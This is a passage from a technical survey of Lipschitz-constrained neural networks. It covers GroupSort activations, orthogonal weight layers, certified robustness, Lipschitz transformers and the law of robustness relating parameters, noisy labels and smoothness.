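Limiting every layer of a ReLU network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 excludes some functions whose own constant is 1. The standard example is |x|, which an unrestricted ReLU network computes with two hidden units as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The inner weights 1 and −1 form a vector of length √2, and so do the outer weights 1 and 1. Scaling both vectors down to length 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

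Anil and colleagues prove that no ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 computes |x| exactly, whatever its size:

1. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the network may not lose any slope on the way to the output.
2. The slope of the output is a sum over the last hidden units. Each unit contributes its outer weight times the slope of its weighted sum if it is on, and nothing if it is off. The outer weights form a vector of length at most 1, and so do the slopes of the weighted sums.
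3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can reach 1 or −1 only if every unit that is off has an outer weight of zero.
4. Every unit that affects the output is therefore on for almost every x. ReLU leaves such a unit's signal unchanged, so the last hidden layer is linear and merges with the output layer.
5. Repeating the argument removes the other hidden layers, until the network is a straight line.

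The same proof applies to any increasing activation that acts on each unit separately and does not magnify differences, and to any function of several variables whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, such as an optimal Wasserstein critic.

The theorem concerns exact representation, but deep ReLU networks with spectral norms of 1 can still approximate |x| as closely as desired. One construction places the x-axis as a line in a plane. Each of N hidden layers rotates the plane by 180/N degrees, then uses one ReLU unit to set one coordinate to zero on the left half of the line. This bends the line at zero by that angle, so after N layers the left half lies on top of the right half. Each bend multiplies the length of the left half by cos(180°/N), so the network's slope for negative x is −0.61 with ten layers and −0.95 with 100.

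Depth does not help when distance means the largest change in any coordinate, so that the limit of 1 applies to the sum of the absolute weights into each unit. Anil and colleagues credit this result to Huster, Chiang and Chadha, and it has a short proof. For any unit, let p be the change in its output when x moves from 0 to 1, and q the change when x moves from 0 to −1. The input itself has p = 1 and q = −1, so |p|, |q| and |p + q| are all at most 1. A weighted sum keeps all three within that limit because its absolute weights add up to at most 1. ReLU does too, because it never enlarges p or q or reverses their signs. The network's output therefore has p + q ≤ 1, but |x| has p + q = 2, so every such network, however large, is wrong by at least ¼ at one of the points −1, 0 and 1.

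A ReLU network under a row-sum limit thus needs a ceiling of 2 to compute a function whose true constant is 1. This rarely matters for clipped networks, because their ceilings are usually far above the slopes they need. It becomes a serious problem when the ceiling is tight, as it must be for a useful guarantee about sensitivity. Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with a limit of 10, and the ReLU network only reached a constant of about 8. As they tightened the limit, more units stayed on for nearly every input. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were always on and so acted as linear units.

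### Sorting activations and orthogonal layers

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, each pair (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the values, so it does not reduce the gradient's norm during backpropagation.

A sorting network can compute |x| with one pair of units. The inner weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turn x into x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the outer weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine these into |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1. Sorting can also compute ReLU(x), which is the larger of x and 0, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) points out.

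The weight matrices can still weaken the gradient if some of their singular values are below 1, which spectral normalisation allows. Anil and colleagues therefore push every singular value to 1, which makes a square matrix orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector. They use an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. In its simplest form it replaces W with

1.5·W − 0.5·W·Wᵀ·W,

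where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The iteration changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions alone. Starting from 0.5, the value goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Two or three rounds per step were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to make the limit tight. If a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, making its matrices orthogonal in this sense loses nothing, because Anil and colleagues prove that the change need not alter the function it computes.

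They compared the methods by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real images and the output of a trained GAN. Every critic with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value. All the critics had three layers and 720 units per layer.

| Activation | Weight matrices | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.12 |
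| ReLU | orthogonal | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Sorting in pairs | spectral normalisation | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Sorting in pairs | orthogonal | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| Sorting in groups of nine | orthogonal | 2.31 | 2.23 |

The activation and the matrices both affect the figure. ReLU with spectral normalisation reaches only 41% of the best critic's figure on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

Later work has produced many other ways to keep matrices orthogonal. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by where the constraint enters. A penalty in the loss pulls the matrices towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. A formula can instead convert freely chosen numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) is the rotation by the angle t, so training can set t to any value. The optimiser can also move along the curved set of orthogonal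 matrices without leaving it.

### Approximating every function with constant 1

Anil and colleagues also proved a universal approximation theorem for these networks. For any single-output function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a closed, bounded region, and any ε > 0, some fully connected network that sorts in pairs stays within ε of the function everywhere on the region. Limits on the network's weights guarantee that its own Lipschitz constant is also at most 1. For Euclidean distance, the weights entering each first-layer unit form a vector of length at most 1, and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit in later layers sum to at most 1.

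The proof shows that these networks have two properties. A single-layer network can pass through any two points if the slope between them is at most 1. Two networks can also run side by side, and sorting their outputs gives the larger and the smaller of the two at every input. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard tool for proving approximation results, a class with these two properties can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 arbitrarily closely.

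The older universal approximation proofs let the layers' Lipschitz constants grow without limit, but here the constant stays at 1 however accurate the approximation is. The drawback is that the class of all functions with constant 1 is as large as the entropy calculation found, and the theorem does not limit the network's width or depth.

The theorem's proof does not work for the networks that train best, which have a spectral norm of 1 in every layer. The proof requires stacking matrices on top of each other, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, but in their experiments they found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

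ReLU networks regain the property if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For example, the layer x − 2·ReLU(x) has constant 1 and equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that such residual networks can approximate every function with constant 1, and in one construction layers of width d + 3 are enough for d inputs. The obstacle in the absolute-value proof therefore comes from the plain layered structure, not from ReLU itself. Brau and colleagues still list the question as open for networks with several outputs, although Anil and colleagues had settled the case where distance means the largest change in any coordinate.

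### Any decision boundary

As with clipped ReLU classifiers, shrinking a network's output does not change its yes-or-no answers, so dividing the output by the network's Lipschitz constant gives an equivalent classifier with constant 1. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this observation to defend networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

They prove that if the inputs labelled yes and those labelled no form two closed sets, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has the right sign on all of them. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. If the two classes are a positive distance apart, a sorting network with constant 1 classifies every input correctly. In an experiment, they fitted a network to the outline of the fourth iteration of the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve.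 Another network with constant 1 reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the constraint does not prevent memorisation.

A known constant also gives a certificate for each answer, which is a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. If a two-class network has constant 1 and its output is 0.3, no change to the input shorter than 0.3 can alter the output's sign. With more than two classes and the same constant, the safe distance is the gap between the two highest outputs divided by √2. The safe distance depends on the constant as well as the gap. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a gap of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has a certified distance of 0.24.

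Such certificates are guaranteed to be valid only if the computed constant is no smaller than the true one. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9 and the iteration starts midway between the corresponding singular vectors. One round gives an estimate of 0.957, and dividing the matrix by this leaves it with norm 1.045. Ten such layers in a row can have a Lipschitz constant of 1.56, which makes the certified distances too large by that factor. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

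### The loss sets the trade-off

If networks with constant 1 can represent any boundary, their reputation for low accuracy needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues blame the loss. For a label y of 1 or −1, the cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. An ordinary network can make up for any τ by enlarging its outputs, but a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot.

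Suppose training can either raise a correct output from 0.5 to 0.7 or correct a mistake by moving an output from −0.05 to 0.05. With a temperature of τ = 1, the first change reduces the loss by 0.071 and the second by only 0.050, so training favours the wider margin over the corrected mistake. With τ = 20, the first change barely reduces the loss, while the second reduces it by 1. Raising the temperature therefore shifts training towards accuracy and away from the large margins that make answers robust.

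At the low extreme, the best network is the optimal Wasserstein critic, which has the largest average certificate but can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes with no inputs in common, every optimal critic has an error rate arbitrarily close to one half. At the high extreme, the network approaches the lowest training error.

On CIFAR-10, they trained convolutional networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and only 0.4 million parameters, varying the temperature or the corresponding setting of two other losses. Across these settings, each gain in robust accuracy lowered ordinary accuracy. The most accurate network reached 88.2% on held-out images without batch normalisation, residual connections or dropout (a common method against overfitting). A network that looks too weak at τ = 1 may thus only have been trained with the wrong loss, though changing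 the loss settings does not remove the trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy.

Cross-entropy causes a different problem for unconstrained networks. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving this loss to zero on a training set with two different labels forces the Lipschitz constant to infinity. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold in 25 passes over the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%.

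### Consistency, and how many examples it takes

Béthune and colleagues prove that, for a Lipschitz loss and inputs from a bounded region, the lowest training error among all functions with a given Lipschitz constant converges to the lowest true error as the number of examples grows. This property, which they call consistency, follows from the covering argument for Lipschitz functions, so it holds for networks of every size, though not for the class of all unconstrained networks.

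The theorem gives no rate, and the actual rate is slow. Béthune and colleagues also study classifiers that answer only when the output is at least m away from zero. They show that the VC dimension of this class is between (1/m)^d and (3/m)^d for inputs in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With m = 0.5 and d = 10, the bounds are about 1,000 and 60 million. For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072 and the lower bound is about 10^925. Béthune and colleagues write that the architecture can be as large as one likes without the risk of overfitting, provided that the margin is right. This is too optimistic for images, because the upper bound, though independent of the network's size, is astronomically large.

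Their experiments show the effect at realistic sample sizes. They trained on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images at several temperatures. At low temperatures, the gap between training and held-out accuracy closed with few examples, but accuracy levelled off early. At high temperatures, closing the gap took many more examples, and an unconstrained network overfitted severely.

Parameter counting still works for small networks. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units, one output and no biases has 620 weights. Clipping them at B = 1 gives a Lipschitz constant of 12,000 with respect to the parameters. If every layer also has spectral norm at most 1, the constant falls to 122, because a change in one layer can no longer grow as it passes through later layers. With a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation gap falls only from 0.073 to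 0.062, since it depends on the logarithm of the constant.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that a shortage of training examples, not a lack of expressiveness, limits robust networks. They construct a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. In the version for a million training examples, each input has 26 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and a tiny 27th coordinate with the same sign as the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the first 26.

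A classifier that reads the last coordinate is always right, but a tiny change to the input can make it wrong. A robust classifier has to learn the label for each of the 67 million combinations of the other coordinates, and a million examples cover at most 1.5% of them. Prach and Lampert prove that every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy over such tasks, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each one.

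Image datasets show a milder version of the same effect. Networks with Lipschitz constant 1 could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's estimate that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given distance alters the result. Adding images from a generative model helps for the same reason, by up to eight points in some cases.

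Larger networks also help. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their layers replace convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image, both of which preserve length exactly. Their certified accuracy at distance 1 was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. So size and data both still limit the results, even though the class contains a good robust classifier.

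### Transformers

The methods above do not carry over directly to transformers, because attention layers are not Lipschitz. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products between the tokens. For example, suppose three tokens have the values 0, t and −t, and the weights are proportional to the exponential of each product. The first token's new value is 0, and it rises at a rate of ⅓ + ⅔t² as its old value increases from 0. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,700 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

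Researchers have replaced the products with distances or with normalised vectors. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz bounds for both replacements, but these bounds grow with the length of the text. Limiting the size of the tokens also works, since the rate in the example is at most 1 when t is at most 1.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, took this route and enforced the limit throughout training. They scaled the products down so that attention has constant 1 for tokens of limited size, and removed layer normalisation, which rescales signals and is not Lipschitz. They also replaced each residual connection, which normally adds a block's output to its input, with a weighted average. With N blocks, the input has weight (N − 1)/N and the output 1/N, so a block with constant 1 leaves the network's constant unchanged.

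They limit the weight matrices after every training step. Their own method, spectral capping, clips singular values much as weight clipping clips individual weights. It reduces the singular values above a limit to roughly that limit and changes the smaller ones little, whereas spectral normalisation shrinks the whole matrix. They avoid computing singular values by applying a polynomial to the matrix, as in Björck's iteration. They found that the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known spectral norm, gave better accuracy at a given Lipschitz constant than the usual AdamW.

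Small networks performed well under tight Lipschitz limits. Two fully connected networks both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one trained with spectral capping had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The capped network lost less accuracy on adversarially altered images. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

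The table shows results for a model with 145 million parameters on internet text. The limit applies to the size of each weight matrix, and accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest signal observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
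| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline thus took four times as much text and a bound of 10^264, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about sensitivity. The bound is so large because Lipschitz constants above 1 compound across blocks. With 24 blocks of constant 100, each residual average multiplies the network's bound by about 5.1, and all 24 multiply it by about 10^17.

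The true constant may be far smaller than the bound, but computing it exactly is intractable for networks of this size. The largest signal in the network with the bound of 10^264 was about a thousandth of the baseline's, so the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows. The limits also stabilised training, since the modified transformer diverged without them.

Brau and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz limits have so far been more useful in transformers for stable training than for certification. A certificate for text also needs a suitable notion of distance, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. They describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and certifies how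 many such edits leave a classifier's answer unchanged.

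## 2021–2026: Fitting noisy labels smoothly and the need for bounded weights

A large network with Lipschitz constant 1 can memorise random labels, as the CIFAR-100 experiment of Béthune and colleagues showed. A small network can memorise them too, but only if its output changes steeply between examples. The law of robustness describes this trade-off. A network with P parameters that fits m noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

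√(md/P).

The proof uses a finite grid of weight settings, as does the proof of the uniform guarantee for clipped networks, so it requires bounded weights. Since 2021, researchers have identified some cases in which the law holds without bounded weights.

### The conjecture for one hidden layer

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) proposed the law in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of n units, which have about nd parameters when inputs have d dimensions. Fitting m labels means solving m equations, so about m/d units can be enough. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, that is about 77 units. They conjectured that for most data sets and any Lipschitz activation, a network that fits the labels perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(m/n). Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with the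 data would then take about one unit per example, or 60,000 units for MNIST.

They proved the conjecture when m is close to d, and for polynomial activations of degree k when m is close to d^k. They also proved a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound based on the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the law to almost any class of functions with P parameters. They make three assumptions:

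- The functions are Lipschitz in the parameters, and no parameter is larger than some fixed power of m and d. Clipped networks of fixed depth satisfy this.
- The labels contain noise. The noise level ν is the average squared error of the best possible prediction, which is the average label for each input. If the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1, the best prediction is 0 and ν = 1.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of them is nearly constant.

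With high probability, every function in the class whose average squared training error is at most ν − ε then has a Lipschitz constant of order at least (ε/√ν) · √(md/P), up to logarithmic factors. Distances are Euclidean, and inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length about 1.

No function has a true error below ν, so a function whose training error is below ν has matched some of the noise in its sample. The law depends on this noise, because without noise even a small class might contain a smooth function that gets every label right.

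Isoperimetry has an exact definition. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant Λ, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−dt²/(2cΛ²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, c is about 1. In 784 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 is therefore more than 0.2 from its average with a probability of at most 3 in 10 million. A single coordinate is an example of such a function. It can range from −1 to 1, but its typical size is only 0.036.

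Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on cubes also satisfy isoperimetry. Real data with distinct categories differ from these distributions, on which a smooth function could hardly tell categories apart. The theorem therefore also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each digit, on which a smooth function can take a different value for each component.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

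The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips and the fit is perfect:

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant Λ before the data arrive, and suppose that its average is at most 0. To fit the labels, f must be at least 1 above its average at every example with label 1. (If the average is positive, the same argument applies to the examples with label −1.)
2. By isoperimetry, this happens at any one example with probability at most about exp(−d/(2Λ²)). About m/2 independent examples have label 1, so f fits them all with probability at most about exp(−md/(4Λ²)).
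3. By the union bound, the chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times as large. It is tiny unless ln N is at least about md/(4Λ²).
4. A finite grid covers the infinite class, and ln N is P times a logarithm. If some network with Lipschitz constant Λ fits the labels, a nearby one on the list nearly fits them. So Λ² must be at least about md/(4P), divided by the logarithm.

For imperfect fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that if the training error is ν − ε, the function's outputs must correlate with the label noise. Isoperimetry makes a correlation of that size unlikely for any single smooth function, and the rest of the proof is the same as for perfect fits.

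### An example with its constants

With m = 60,000 examples, d = 784 inputs and P = 500,000 parameters, √(md/P) is about 9.7. Reducing it to 1 requires about 47 million parameters. These figures omit the constants and the logarithm, which matter a great deal here.

The table shows the four steps for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with weights clipped to [−1, 1], inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, and a perfect fit to coin-flip labels. The last column uses the explicit constants that Peter (2026) proves for the general law in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*.

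| Hidden units | Parameters | √(md/P) | Lower bound from the four steps | Lower bound from Peter's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 100,000 | 21.7 | 2.9 | 0.012 |
| 636 | 500,000 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 0.005 |
| 60,000 | 47 million | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

Any function that fits these labels needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.6, however many parameters it has, because the closest two examples with opposite labels are about 1.25 apart. The four steps give a stronger bound than 1.6 only for networks with fewer than about 300,000 parameters. Peter's theorem covers imperfect fits and all isoperimetric distributions, but its constants are far from optimal. For the network with 636 units, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would exceed 1 only with more than about 2.5 billion examples.

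A construction by Bubeck and Sellke shows that the formula has the right form. Their function places a small bump at each example, whose height is that example's label. Random points in high dimension are far apart, so the bumps do not overlap and their slopes stay moderate. The function has m(d + 1) parameters, here 47 million. Projecting the inputs onto 78 dimensions first reduces this to 4.7 million, but it also shrinks distances by a factor of about √10, so the bumps must be about 3.2 times as steep, as the formula predicts.

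Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a comparison they stress is highly speculative. Accuracy on adversarially altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If digits vary in only 15 to 150 directions, md is between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Since the constants change the example by a factor of eight or more, these numbers are at best a rough guide to scale.

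The law still applies to pruned networks. If only s of a network's P parameters are nonzero, s replaces P in the formula, and P appears only in a logarithm. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the trade-off from squared error to classification, where combining low training error with stable predictions again requires on the order of md parameters.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

The factor d in the formula comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a version for any bounded inputs, but the lower bound falls to order √(m/P). With 60,000 examples and 500,000 parameters this is 0.35, so it gives no information about a network with more parameters than examples. They also prove a bound of order m^(1/d) that holds for any kind of function. With 60,000 examples, this bound is 3 for ten inputs but 1.01 for 784, so it is substantial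 only in low dimension.

Peter shows that a weaker condition than isoperimetry is enough for the factor d. The probability that a smooth function is far from its average may fall exponentially with the distance, as it does when every input follows a Laplace distribution, instead of with the square of the distance. The full factor requires the logarithm of the number of grid networks, plus a small term for the failure probability, to be at most 61 times the number of examples. The logarithm is about 15 per parameter, so this allows about four parameters per example. Beyond this limit the lower bound weakens, and Peter gives distributions for which the weakening is unavoidable in much larger classes.

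### Where the proof needs bounded weights

The grid in the last step is finite only because the weights lie in a bounded box. The bound depends on the logarithm of the box's width, as the uniform guarantee does. Widening the range from [−1, 1] to [−100, 100] lowers the bound for the network with 636 units by about a fifth.

Depth has a larger effect because the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of layers D, which lowers the bound to √(md/(DP)). Bubeck and Sellke note that the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate, as it does in networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

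With no limit on the weights, the law can fail completely. A single real number can index a list of functions that contains an approximation to every Lipschitz function on a bounded region, in the same way that the one weight in sin(wx) can encode any labelling. Bubeck and Sellke turn this into a network with three layers:

1. They divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, leaving out thin strips around the borders. If there are at most 2^d/100 examples, then with high probability at least three quarters of them lie outside the strips in a cell of their own.
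2. There are 2^(2^d) ways to give each cell the value 1 or −1. For each of them, some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 100·d^(3/2) takes these values on the cells.
3. By a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, a network with two layers represents each of these functions exactly, if its activation can be any continuous function. Bubeck and Sellke combine all the activations into one by placing them on separate stretches of the number line, and the biases select the right stretch.
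4. The last layer has one adjustable number a. When a is the whole number ℓ, the network computes the ℓ-th function on the list.

For any random labels, some value of a therefore fits at least three quarters of them. With 40 inputs and 11 billion examples, the law would require a one-parameter network to have a Lipschitz constant of order 660,000, but this network's constant is at most about 25,000.

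The network is Lipschitz both in its input and in a, so it violates only the assumption that the parameters are bounded. With 40 inputs, a can have 330 billion digits. Clipping a to [−100, 100] leaves about 100 functions from the list, and the chance that one of them fits billions of coin-flip labels is negligible.

The activation in this network is extremely complicated, and Bubeck and Sellke could not describe it explicitly. They left open whether networks with ordinary activations such as ReLU can break the law in the same way.

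### Covering functions instead of weights

The counterexample has three layers, while the original conjecture concerned two and placed no limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that conjecture in July 2026 for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight pieces, up to one logarithm. For Gaussian inputs or inputs spread evenly over a sphere in three or more dimensions, a ReLU network with n hidden units that fits the labels ε below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least

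C₁ · ε · √( m / ((n + 1) · ln(C₂(n + 1)md/ε)) ),

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed positive numbers.

Many weight settings give the same function, so a cover of the functions can be finite when a grid of weights is not. For example, the network 1,000·ReLU(x) − 999·ReLU(x) has large weights but computes only ReLU(x). Shmalo first removes such redundancy. Moving the length of the inner weights into the outer weight turns every unit into

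α · ReLU(u·x − t),

where u has length 1. Units that bend along the same plane merge into one, and units that do not bend anywhere in the region become part of a linear term.

By the rigidity lemma, for inputs in a ball, every unit in the remaining network has a kink of size |α| ≤ 2Λ, where Λ is the function's Lipschitz constant. To prove this, we can take a point on the plane where one unit bends and no other unit does. Such a point exists because two different planes overlap only in a set of lower dimension. Every other unit is linear near this point, so crossing the plane at right angles changes the function's slope by exactly α. Both slopes lie between −Λ and Λ, so they differ by at most 2Λ.

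Large kinks in different places therefore cannot cancel without making the function steep. The network 1,000·ReLU(x) − 1,000·ReLU(x − 0.001) always outputs a value from 0 to 1, but its slope between the two kinks is 1,000.

Every function with Lipschitz constant Λ can now be described by bounded numbers, however large the original weights were. The description consists of n directions of length 1, n thresholds, n kink sizes and a linear term that Shmalo bounds in the same way. A grid over these numbers gives a finite cover, and the logarithm of its size is of order nd times a logarithmic factor. Isoperimetry and the union bound then complete the proof as before. The limit on the Lipschitz constant thus replaces the clipping in Bubeck and Sellke's proof.

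Shmalo also proves a version that counts the planes along which the function bends instead of the units. A clipped network that uses 500 identical copies to imitate one steep unit counts as having a single unit, so copying units does not help it fit noise smoothly.

For very wide networks the bound is nearly optimal. In sufficiently high dimension, Shmalo builds a ReLU network with two hidden units per example that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5. None of its weights exceeds 4, so clipping at B = 4 would not prevent this memorisation. It is not known whether narrower networks with one hidden layer can also have Lipschitz constants close to √(m/n). In a small test, Shmalo trained networks to fit 192 random examples in 24 dimensions while penalising steepness. With 24, 96 and 384 units the measured Lipschitz constants were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(m/n) fell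 from 2.8 to 0.7. The training may not have found the smoothest networks.

### Smooth activations

The rigidity lemma fails for smooth activations. The softplus network that approximates x² needs ever larger outer weights as it becomes more accurate, but its slope between −1 and 1 stays at about 2 or less. Units with slightly different inner weights nearly cancel at every point, so bounding the Lipschitz constant does not bound the weights.

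For very narrow networks, Shmalo proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for every Lipschitz activation. A network with n hidden units and a linear term depends on its input through at most n + 1 numbers. With one unit, that is two numbers, so the examples can be treated as points in a disc. Among m random points in a disc, some with opposite labels must lie within a distance of order 1/√m, so a perfect fit needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √m, with no logarithmic factor.

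The bound from this argument shrinks quickly with width, since it is of order m^(1/(n+1))/√(n+1) for n units and m examples. With 60,000 examples, it is about 170 for one unit and below 1 for ten, leaving out constants. A sharper version of the argument proves the conjectured rate for two or three units under some conditions on the dimension. For wider networks with smooth activations and unbounded weights, the conjecture is still open in general. Even for ReLU, it is not known whether the logarithm is necessary.

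### Fitting noise and predicting well

Too few parameters combined with a tight Lipschitz limit make it impossible to fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke also derive a uniform guarantee from the same argument. For a Lipschitz loss and inputs from one isoperimetric distribution, the generalisation gap of every function on a list of N functions with Lipschitz constant at most Λ is of order

Λ · √(c ln N/(md)) + 1/√m.

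The usual bound contains √((ln N)/m), so the Lipschitz limit helps when Λ is below √d. For the clipped network with 636 units and 60,000 examples, this term is about 11, which makes the bound useless for a loss between 0 and 1. With Λ = 1, the new first term is about 0.4, before constants.

Clipping alone does not provide this improvement. At B = 1, the Lipschitz constant of this network can reach 17,800, far above √d = 28. Clipping would guarantee a constant of 1 only if B were reduced to about 0.0075. Methods that limit each layer's spectral norm impose that constant directly.

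A model can also have a small generalisation gap and still predict poorly. On a single isoperimetric distribution, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 hardly varies, so it cannot follow a target that varies much. Its training and true errors are then close because both are high.

Conversely, a function that fits noise can predict well. Suppose a function gives the best possible prediction except within a distance of ½ of a training example, where it bends to match the noisy label. Its training error is zero. With 60,000 random examples on the sphere in 784 dimensions, a new input almost never falls that close to a training example, so the true error is practically ν, the lowest possible. The bends add at most 4 to the function's slope, so it can be fairly smooth, although describing it takes tens of millions of parameters.

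*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the relation exact. Since no function has a true error below ν, any function with a training error of ν − ε has a generalisation gap of at least ε. Ruling out these functions removes fits with misleadingly low training error, but it puts no upper limit on the true error of the rest.

They also consider an adversary who can move each input by up to ρ. If ν = 1, ε = 0.5, Λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap between the worst-case errors on new and training data is still at least 0.35. Bubeck and Sellke had called the interplay between fitting, smoothness and robust accuracy on new data "a fantastic open problem". This lower bound settles only part of it.

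The law does not apply to networks that do not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved robustness. The size required by the law is therefore needed only for fitting noisy labels smoothly, and a smaller network can still predict well if its training error stays near ν.

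## 2018–2026: What a bounded weight range costs in width and depth

The uniform guarantee for clipped networks and the general law of robustness both rely on bounded weights. If the width is unlimited, the bound does not reduce expressiveness, because many copies of a ReLU unit can replace one large weight. For a network of fixed size, however, clipping removes functions from the class. Since 2018, mathematicians have worked out how many extra units or layers are needed to recover them.

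### Depth in place of large weights

A ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and weights between −0.1 and 0.1 needs 50,000 units, or about 150,000 parameters, to reach a slope of 500. Four hidden layers of 85 units can reach it with about 22,000 parameters. If every weight equals B and every bias is zero, L hidden layers of n units turn a positive input x into B(nB)^L · x, which is 522x for the four-layer network. Each extra layer multiplies the largest possible slope by nB, so extra layers increase it only if nB is above 1, which at B = 0.1 means more than ten units per layer.

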